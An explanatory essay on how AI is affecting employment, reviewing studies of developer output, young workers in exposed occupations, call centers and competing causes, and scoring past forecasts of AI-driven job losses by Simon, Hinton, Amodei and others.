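In the year after a company buys AI tools for its programmers, they may write code several times as fast but release only slightly more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this gap for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. By 2026, there had been three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of using all three.

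| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that each stage combines human effort with the output of the previous stage. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and AI has sped up those jobs much less.

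They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor *A*, the output of the next grows by a factor of

[*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one. Suppose *θ* is 1/2. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8, the next stage produces 24 percent more. If the amount of code becomes infinite, the next stage produces only 26 percent more. At that point, better code generation is almost useless, and only faster reviewing would help.

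The study was observational, so it may overstate the tools' effect if developers adopt them just when they have a lot to build. The researchers found no sign that adopters' activity was already growing faster than that of the developers they were matched with. But their estimate for autocomplete, about 40 percent more commits, is higher than the 26 percent from earlier field experiments, so it may be somewhat exaggerated. Exaggeration could explain the gap between commits and releases only if it affected commits much more.

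Even the extra releases may not have been much use to anyone. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

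Merali's experiment found a different human bottleneck. On analytical tasks, experts rated the best models' unaided work above 6 out of 7. People who used AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Employers would do better to leave the person out of such tasks, so this kind of bottleneck may disappear once they notice it.

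Others will take longer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test or which calculation to run. That delays the large gains without ruling them out. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines have historically improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automating a task therefore brings further gains for years after the switch, which a single figure for the saving doesn't capture.

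### From output to jobs

The formula gives how much labor is saved but not how many jobs are lost. In Acemoglu's estimate, AI saves the time of 12 workers in every 1,000. In the corrected version of Merali's estimate, it saves the time of 127, or 29 with the 23 percent restored. Whether those workers lose their jobs depends first on how much more customers buy.

Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers serve ten clients each, or 10,000 in all. AI lets each bookkeeper serve 20, and competition cuts the price in half. If the lower price brings in 5,000 new clients, there is work for 15,000/20 = 750 bookkeepers, and 250 lose their jobs. If the number of clients instead triples to 30,000, there is work for 1,500. Employment stays at 1,000 if the number of clients doubles to 20,000, in which case customers spend as much in total as before. If labor is the only cost, employment rises only when the lower price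 leads customers to spend more in total.

We can't predict which of these will happen from an exposure rating, because the rating describes the task and not the customers. Flat use of new apps is a bad sign for programmers who write software for the public, but it is weak evidence about demand from companies.

Wages may also change instead of employment, or in the opposite direction. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that computers seemed likely to eliminate 40 years ago:

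| | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Up 39% | Down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | Down 13% | Up 175% |

Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. For accounting clerks, these were the easy parts of the job, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people could do it and it paid better. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over the hard parts, such as tracking stock and working out prices. That left counting and shelving, which many more people could do, and the new workers pushed wages down.

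Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall. Taxi drivers had a similar experience to inventory clerks. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), the number of drivers grew by 249 percent from 2000 to 2020 while their wages stagnated, because apps replaced their knowledge of the streets. Loss of expertise can't be the whole explanation in either case, because demand changed too. Amazon and other online shops needed huge numbers of warehouse workers in the same years, and Uber made it much easier to find a ride. The totals don't show how much of the change came from demand and how much from expertise.

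New kinds of work may also employ some of the people whose labor AI replaces. US statistical agencies didn't recognize web designer as a job before 1990 or data scientist before 2018, so nobody estimating exposure in 1980 could have included either. But Autor and Thompson point out that the new jobs usually go to different people. Few of the factory workers whom machines displaced became programmers.

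Autor and Thompson's distinction implies, oddly, that people who call language models mimics are the ones who should expect fewer jobs. If the models can handle only familiar cases, they will tend to take the easier part of a job and leave the rest to experts. The occupation should then have fewer jobs and better pay, as happened with accounting clerks. If the models can supply real expertise, more people will be able to do skilled work with their help, and the occupation should have more jobs and lower pay, as happened with inventory clerks. The rule has exceptions, because what is familiar to a machine can be the hardest part for a person. For example, taxi drivers take years to learn London's streets, but a machine can get them all from a map.

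## What has happened to employment since 2022

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected it to add more than 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Neither figure is good evidence for or against mass automation by AI. Better evidence comes from comparing workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't.

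### Why the national totals can hide an effect

The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are working or looking. Anyone who gives up looking drops out of both numbers, which lowers the unemployment rate. It also lowers the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking. Retirement and lower immigration also reduce the number of people working or looking. One economist quoted by Carbonaro says the United States therefore needs to add fewer jobs than before to keep nearly everyone employed.

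A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, though. Average hourly pay rose by only 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest rate since May 2021, while inflation was near 4 percent. Employers who couldn't find enough staff would normally raise pay faster than that. Demand for workers has probably weakened along with supply, and the totals can't show whether AI contributed.

Slow hiring is also easy to miss when layoffs are rare. If a fraction *s* of workers become unemployed each month and a fraction *f* of the unemployed find jobs, the unemployment rate settles at

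*s* / (*s* + *f*)

Suppose *s* is 1.5 percent and *f* is 36 percent, which gives an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent. If employers hire less and *f* falls to 30 percent, the rate rises to 4.8 percent. But if they also lay off fewer people and *s* falls to 1.25 percent, the rate returns to 4.0 percent, even though the average job search now takes 3.3 months instead of 2.8. These numbers are invented, but Carbonaro describes employers in 2026 as similarly cautious about both adding and cutting staff. This is much harder on people looking for their first job than on people who already have one.

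### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study of AI and young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, all at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using Eloundou and colleagues' β score, and followed employment from the month ChatGPT came out.

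| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | Up 6% |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | Up 4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups | Down 11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed groups | Up 10% |

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of other young people (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

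The 19 percent gap combines an 11 percent fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs with growth in the comparison group. Some of that growth may be a result of the fall. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead, the groups become 90 and 110. The gap is then 18 percent, although everyone has a job. In the ADP records, the two changes nearly cancel out, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. Employment grew in every older age group, however, so young people as a whole did fall behind.

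The study first reported a gap of 13 percent in August 2025, after adjusting for whatever else was happening at each firm. By the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It has therefore grown by four points in about a year, not the six implied by comparing the latest figure with the original 13 percent. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that the firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to technical choices.

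The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A count of layoffs that employers blame on AI would therefore miss nearly all of the gap.

It would barely show in national totals either. Of every 1,000 workers in the sample, fewer than 100 are aged 22 to 25, and about 57 percent of those were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among these exposed young workers comes to about 12 jobs, or 1.2 percent of the total, over three and a half years. The national share is probably smaller, because ADP's clients employ more people in exposed occupations than the average firm does.

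The kind of AI use seems to matter too. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Occupations where Claude did more tasks for users lost more workers aged 22 to 25, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use. Use that helped people do tasks themselves had no clear connection with young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

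Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. This pattern, which follows Polanyi's distinction, doesn't favor either view of language models. It is roughly what one would expect from a statistical mimic trained on text, which would take over the part of a job that somebody has written down, and that part is most of what a new graduate can offer an employer. But a truly intelligent machine with no experience of the workplace would also be best at that part. The evidence for the pattern is also weak, because occupations that rely on codified knowledge tend to require degrees. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the link between codified knowledge and young people's employment is no longer statistically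 significant.

Autor and Thompson's account predicts fewer jobs and better pay if language models take the easier part of a job. So far, young workers have had fewer jobs but not better pay. Base pay has changed little with exposure to language models, but it excludes bonuses and stock, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that are also the most exposed.

### How well the finding holds up

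Young people in jobs exposed to AI also differ from other young people in other ways. Most obviously, they are more likely to be graduates. In the least exposed group, graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation. The next table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed groups changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for such differences.

| Adjustment | Change in employment, most exposed group relative to least exposed, ages 22 to 25 |
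|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. The adjustment for education is right if the pandemic left graduates worse prepared for work. But if AI hurts graduates because it supplies what they learned in college, the adjustment removes part of the effect of AI. Education is unlikely to explain the whole split, which also appears among occupations that employ few graduates.

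A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which could easily be chance. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. But in education, health care and public administration, the exposed occupations did worse than the others in the ADP records and much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers account for some of the difference. The finding therefore looks fairly solid for young people in business offices, but the data don't support applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy.

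Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when that year's graduates entered the job market. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that these graduates might face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in their unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people who hadn't been to college. Including people who want a job but aren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the 2026 increase in this broader rate still wasn't statistically significant.

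Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now manages a shop is missing from ADP's count of young programmers but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against mass unemployment among graduates, but much weaker evidence about whether they got the jobs they trained for.

### Longer searches without more layoffs

Unemployment data also point to slower hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a November paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing or leaving jobs any faster than before.

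In *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed brief, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) describe AI exposure as an important but not dominant factor in slow hiring. They find that the chance of finding a job fell most for people with steady work histories in highly exposed occupations, but this group is too small to explain the national decline. Less exposed workers account for about half of the fall since mid-2023, and AI is unlikely to be the direct cause of their difficulties.

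The effects of slow hiring can build up while the headline unemployment rate stays low. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. Graduates are still less likely than others to be out of work that long, but the difference is shrinking.

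### Two studies that find no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Denmark's monthly records of every worker's earnings and hours to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including marketing, IT support and teaching. They compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't, and did the same for workplaces. Most employers in these occupations had launched some chatbot initiative within two years of ChatGPT's release, and workers generally said the tools made them more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out any larger than 2 percent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested heavily in chatbots.

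The firms did add tasks such as checking AI output. People who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few did so to affect average earnings.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before companies used AI agents widely. Adoption has grown a lot since then, at least in the United States. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Tucker Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 were using AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier. But the end date can't fully explain the difference between the Danish and American results, because the gap in the ADP records was already large by 2024. The design of the Danish study may explain more of it. If every firm in an occupation becomes reluctant to hire, whether or not it has adopted AI, comparing adopters with other firms will show no difference.

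The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks at the whole US labor market instead. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first edition of the lab's analysis, from 2025. The researchers measured how the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, reasoning that large-scale automation by AI would leave fewer people working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the mix was broadly stable. An update on October 14, 2026 again found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

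This is strong evidence against large and general job losses, but weak evidence against smaller ones. If the only effect of AI were to remove 12 junior jobs in every 1,000, the mix of occupations would change by about 1 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. The mix would not change at all if young people lost jobs to older people in the same occupation.

### Call centers

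If mass automation has begun anywhere, it should be visible in call centers, where many of the questions are familiar. Within a month of its launch, Klarna's chatbot was handling two-thirds of the company's customer service chats.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds in the ADP records that employment of young US customer service representatives fell after ChatGPT came out, while employment of older ones held fairly steady or grew. The records show no general collapse in employment even in this occupation.

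Employment figures for a single country can overstate or understate AI's effect, because companies can move this work abroad. Suppose a company has 100 agents in the United States. A chatbot takes over the work of 30, and the company moves another 40 jobs to Manila. American employment falls by 70 and Philippine employment rises by 40. Someone who saw only the American figures would attribute 70 lost jobs to AI instead of 30, and someone who saw only the Philippine figures would conclude that AI had replaced no one.

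Job growth in a low-wage country would also be poor evidence that machines can't do the work, because a chatbot that costs less than an American agent may still cost more than one in Manila. If chatbots keep getting cheaper, low wages may stop protecting those jobs.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make expanding more expensive, so firms hire less, which hurts people starting their careers first. Axios raised this possibility in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Many companies, especially in technology, had also hired too many people during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that. Immigration has fallen too, which leaves fewer people available to work.

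These causes can all slow employment growth, so a fall below the old trend doesn't show which of them are responsible. For example, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report which finds that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the 1.5 million shortfall reflects everything that has affected white-collar employment since 2019, including the pandemic. The report mentions interest rates and earlier overhiring as possible causes.

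It helps to ask what else each cause would do.

| Cause | What else it should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Hurt construction and other rate-sensitive work most, and ease when rates fall | The gap for young workers kept widening after rates peaked |
| Earlier overhiring | Return exposed jobs to their position before the pandemic, then stop | They were back there by late 2022, then fell about 17 points further |
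| Less immigration | Make workers scarce, raising pay and shortening job searches | Pay grew slowly, and searches got longer in exposed occupations |

None of the three fits the young-worker gap well. If the missing immigrants would mostly have worked on farms, on building sites and in kitchens, where exposure to AI is low, lower immigration should have narrowed the gap. The interest-rate test is the least convincing, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured sensitivity to rates using rate changes from before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods. Rates may have hurt software and finance more in 2022 than that measure suggests.

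A more direct test would compare young applicants for the same kind of job at firms that adopt AI and firms that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did for earnings and hours. The American study couldn't do this because ADP hides its clients' names. The comparison could still mislead, because firms that adopt AI may already be growing faster, which would hide any jobs they cut. A firm can also respond to AI before using it. Axios mentions an IT services company that told the Federal Reserve it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

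Ideally, a software supplier would introduce an AI tool region by region, in an order unrelated to how business was going. Researchers could then compare hiring at similar firms that got the tool earlier and later. They would also need total employment in each region, to count jobs lost at firms whose customers had moved to a competitor with AI. Interest rates and immigration would affect early and late regions alike, so a difference in hiring between them would be good evidence of AI's effect.

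### What the figures rule out and what they allow

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, or even a fall in total employment in the most exposed occupations. Anyone who forecast either by this date was wrong. But employment figures measure jobs, and mass automation is about tasks. The economist Guy Berger notes in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than almost anyone's. A forecast that machines would write most code could therefore be right even though programmers' employment has not fallen.

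Either AI or a combination of pandemic schooling and slow hiring may account for most of the gap for young workers in exposed occupations. AI very likely contributed, since hiring fell most where people hand tasks over to the models and the gap has outlasted the obvious temporary causes. Tucker Smith (2026) concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, written for the Dallas Fed, that generative AI has probably reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. Berger agrees that AI probably plays some role in unemployment among young graduates, but says it can't explain the entire rise. Either way, the effect so far is closer to 1 percent of jobs than to 10 percent.

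Some effects would not be visible yet. The ADP records stop in June 2026, so they can't show the effects of models released that autumn. Pay adjusts slowly, and firms that are still reorganizing around AI may not know how many people they need. New companies may operate with fewer junior employees from the start, and the ADP sample underrepresents small firms. The slowest effect will be on the supply of experts. Someone who failed to get a first job in 2024 won't have ten years of experience in 2034, so employers who still need experts then will have fewer to choose from.

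## How forecasts of large job losses have held up

To score a forecast of job losses, you need an event people can look up, a deadline, and a baseline of what would probably have happened without AI. You can check whether "unemployment will reach 10 percent by May 2030" came true, but "AI will devastate office work" is too vague. The baseline matters because US unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and nearly 15 percent in 2020, and language models caused neither rise, so another spike wouldn't by itself prove the forecaster right.

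Until a forecast's deadline passes, nobody can say whether it is right, but they can check whether events are on pace to fulfill it. Most of these forecasts combine a claim about machines with a claim about jobs. Each claim needs its own score, because a machine can learn a task on schedule without anyone losing work.

A forecast's exact wording matters too. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety work, traced many early AI predictions to their sources. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had made up the quote. Forecasters also often say that AI "could" eliminate a job without giving a probability. Such a forecast can't strictly be wrong, so readers can only judge whether the warning was reasonable.

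### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Many people date the line to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in his book *The Shape of Automation*, but even that later date puts the deadline at 1985. His claim about machines was wrong, since computers in 1985 couldn't hold a conversation or drive a truck.

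Simon predicted that people would still have work, although people often cite him as having wrongly predicted its end. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Simon goes on to argue that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 60 reports or make 6 repairs in an hour, and a person can write 2 reports or make 1 repair. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to make one repair it could write 10 reports, while a person could write only 2. Leaving repairs to people therefore gets more reports written for the same number of repairs.

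The argument depends on machine time being scarce. If a firm can rent another hour of machine time for the price of one report, a repair by machine costs a sixth of that price, and nobody will pay a person more for the repair. We can use comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would do, but that doesn't show they could live on the pay.

Simon expected people to keep work that involved rough physical surroundings, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that these predictions "hold up remarkably well". In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon called automation a "bogeyman" and pointed out that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technological change. He expected average income to double between 1986 and 2006, and thought people would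 have no difficulty finding ways to spend it.

Simon was right that automation would not cause mass unemployment by 1985. Unemployment was about 7 percent that year, after two deep recessions. But he assumed there would be machines that could do everything, and those machines never arrived. The outcome is almost no evidence about whether people would have kept their jobs if such machines had existed.

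### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. Some retellings omit his qualification, quoted in The New Republic, that "it might be 10 years," but that period has now passed too.

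The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice about training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and who is allowed to interpret them.

Hinton was partly right about diagnosis. AI can detect some conditions well, but most of the radiology programs that Gans describes, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, check one type of image for one kind of finding, such as lung nodules on a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch among dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Hinton told The New York Times in a 2025 email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

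The advice was wrong. The next table combines figures from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), Gans, and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

| Measure | US figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | A record 1,208 in 2025, up 4% in a year |
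| Advertised jobs | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |
| Caseload | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Official employment projection, 2024 to 2034 | Up 5%, compared with 3% for all occupations |

In another survey, which Gans cites, average pay was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35 percent over the same period, so real pay rose by about 10 percent, even though the job had been forecast to disappear.

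Reading images takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes to overseeing scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software read every image perfectly and for free, hospitals with the same number of patients would still need about two-thirds of their radiologists. Even then, if the number of patients rose by half, they would need as many radiologists as they have now.

Actual savings have been smaller. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The company Rad AI says its software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves close to an hour a shift. If every radiologist used it and shifts lasted ten hours, each case would take about 10 percent less time. But with 25 percent more cases, hospitals would still need about 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 times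 as many radiologists. Scanning has become faster and cheaper, partly because of AI, and this has helped increase the number of cases.

The rules would also have protected radiologists' jobs if the machines had been better. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The makers of a radiology program need new approval whenever they retrain it. Insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients. The hospital Doctorow describes, which fires all but one of its radiologists, has not become typical.

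Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. They were clearly at risk and have come to no harm, which Gans thinks should make us more confident about everyone else. But radiologists have protections that a helpdesk agent or a junior copywriter lacks: a law that requires a licensed human to finish the work, a shortage of radiologists, and a growing number of elderly patients. Radiology is good evidence that a machine can take over part of a job without reducing employment, but it is weaker evidence about jobs without those protections.

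Hinton's advice would have been bad even if the machines had arrived only a little late. A doctor who began a five-year residency in 2016 would have qualified in 2021 and had about five well-paid years since. The New Republic's writer, a physician in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### Amodei's one to five years

Dario Amodei's forecast is easier to check. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, but the five-year period ends in May 2030.

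Neither forecast is close to being met. Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in three and a half years to reach even the lower figure. The nearest measure of entry-level jobs is the employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it fell by 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 3 percent a year. The decline would have to speed up to about 14 percent a year to reach 50 percent by May 2030. AI may not have caused all of the decline so far.

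Amodei deserves some credit for the order of events. Axios described a sequence in which employers first stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace workers with AI. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs has slowed while layoffs have stayed rare. That fits the first two steps, but it also fits a forecast in which employers never go on to replace existing workers with AI.

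Amodei has returned to the subject several times since then:

| Date | What Amodei said | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years |
| January 2026 | AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years |
| May 2026 | If AI does 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job" | None |
| June 2026 | Enduring job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" | None |

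Amodei's January statement, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, changed his earlier forecast in two ways. He wrote "disrupt" instead of "wipe out", a much weaker claim because a job can change completely and still exist. He also repeated "one to five years" eight months later, which moved the deadline back by eight months.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei argued in May that the 10 percent of a job left after automation expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. He invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. But if lawyers become ten times as productive, they all keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If clients want three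 times as much, 70 percent of the lawyers lose their jobs.

Klein notes in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* that the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet came out in 1979. But Autor and Thompson found that employment of accounting clerks, who did the simpler work, fell by about a third between 1980 and 2018.

In May, Amodei added the caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and may strain the economy more than usual. By June he was emphasizing lasting job losses again and proposing long-term income support, according to Business Today's *We should do everything we can to prevent it* (2026). The May and June statements contain no numbers to check against outcomes, so his 2025 forecast is still the one to judge him by.

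Anthropic itself has been more cautious. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published in June, says that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches policies to scenarios, such as expanded unemployment insurance for the "10% scenario". In September, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported that the company had outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market, including the loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years. These are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if certain assumptions hold. They can be useful for planning, but a set of scenarios that runs from mild to severe will fit most outcomes.

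In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he doesn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His forecast conflicts with the more alarming ones. If McCrory is right, the losses that Amodei described would have to happen between July 2027 and May 2030.

### Altman and Suleyman

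Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in Sydney in May 2026 that the company had been "roughly right" about the technology since launching ChatGPT but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects (Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026)). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this".

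It is hard to check how wrong Altman was. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that he warned in June 2025 that entire categories of jobs could vanish, but he gave no share of employment and no date. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in the week of Altman's reversal, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their executives a reason to sound reassuring, so it is better to judge their forecasts by numbers and dates than by tone.

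Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, set the shortest deadline. In February 2026, according to the writer Cal Newport, he predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Klein quotes him as saying that AI would fully automate most white-collar work in the same period. That is a much bolder claim, because companies could go on paying people to do tasks that AI performs just as well.

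Whether Suleyman's forecast about machines has come true may depend on the test, and he didn't name one. Judging by GPT-5.4's score on GDPval, someone could say it had nearly come true by March 2026, but it could still seem some way off by Epoch AI's standard for employees, which no model met in November. Both sides will probably be able to claim in August that they were right.

### Large losses without general intelligence

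Other forecasters expected large effects from machines they considered quite limited. The best-known example is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

With help from machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne first judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then took nine O*NET ratings of how much an occupation requires abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model relating these ratings to their 70 judgments and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers.

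Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do 47 percent of jobs after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. In terms of the task formula, they estimated something like exposure and left out the share of exposed tasks that firms find worth automating. Many people took the estimate as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs would disappear, and *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT* (Benanav, 2023) describes it that way.

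Benanav's better objection is that jobs with the same title differ. In 2016, researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, repeated the analysis, allowing more for these differences, and found that fewer than 10 percent of US jobs were likely to be automated. An invented example shows how the number can fall so far. Suppose 100 bookkeepers have an average risk of 72 percent, so all of them count as high risk. If 80 of them deal with clients and have a risk of 68 percent, while the other 20 have a risk of 88 percent, the average is still 72 percent but only those 20 count as high risk.

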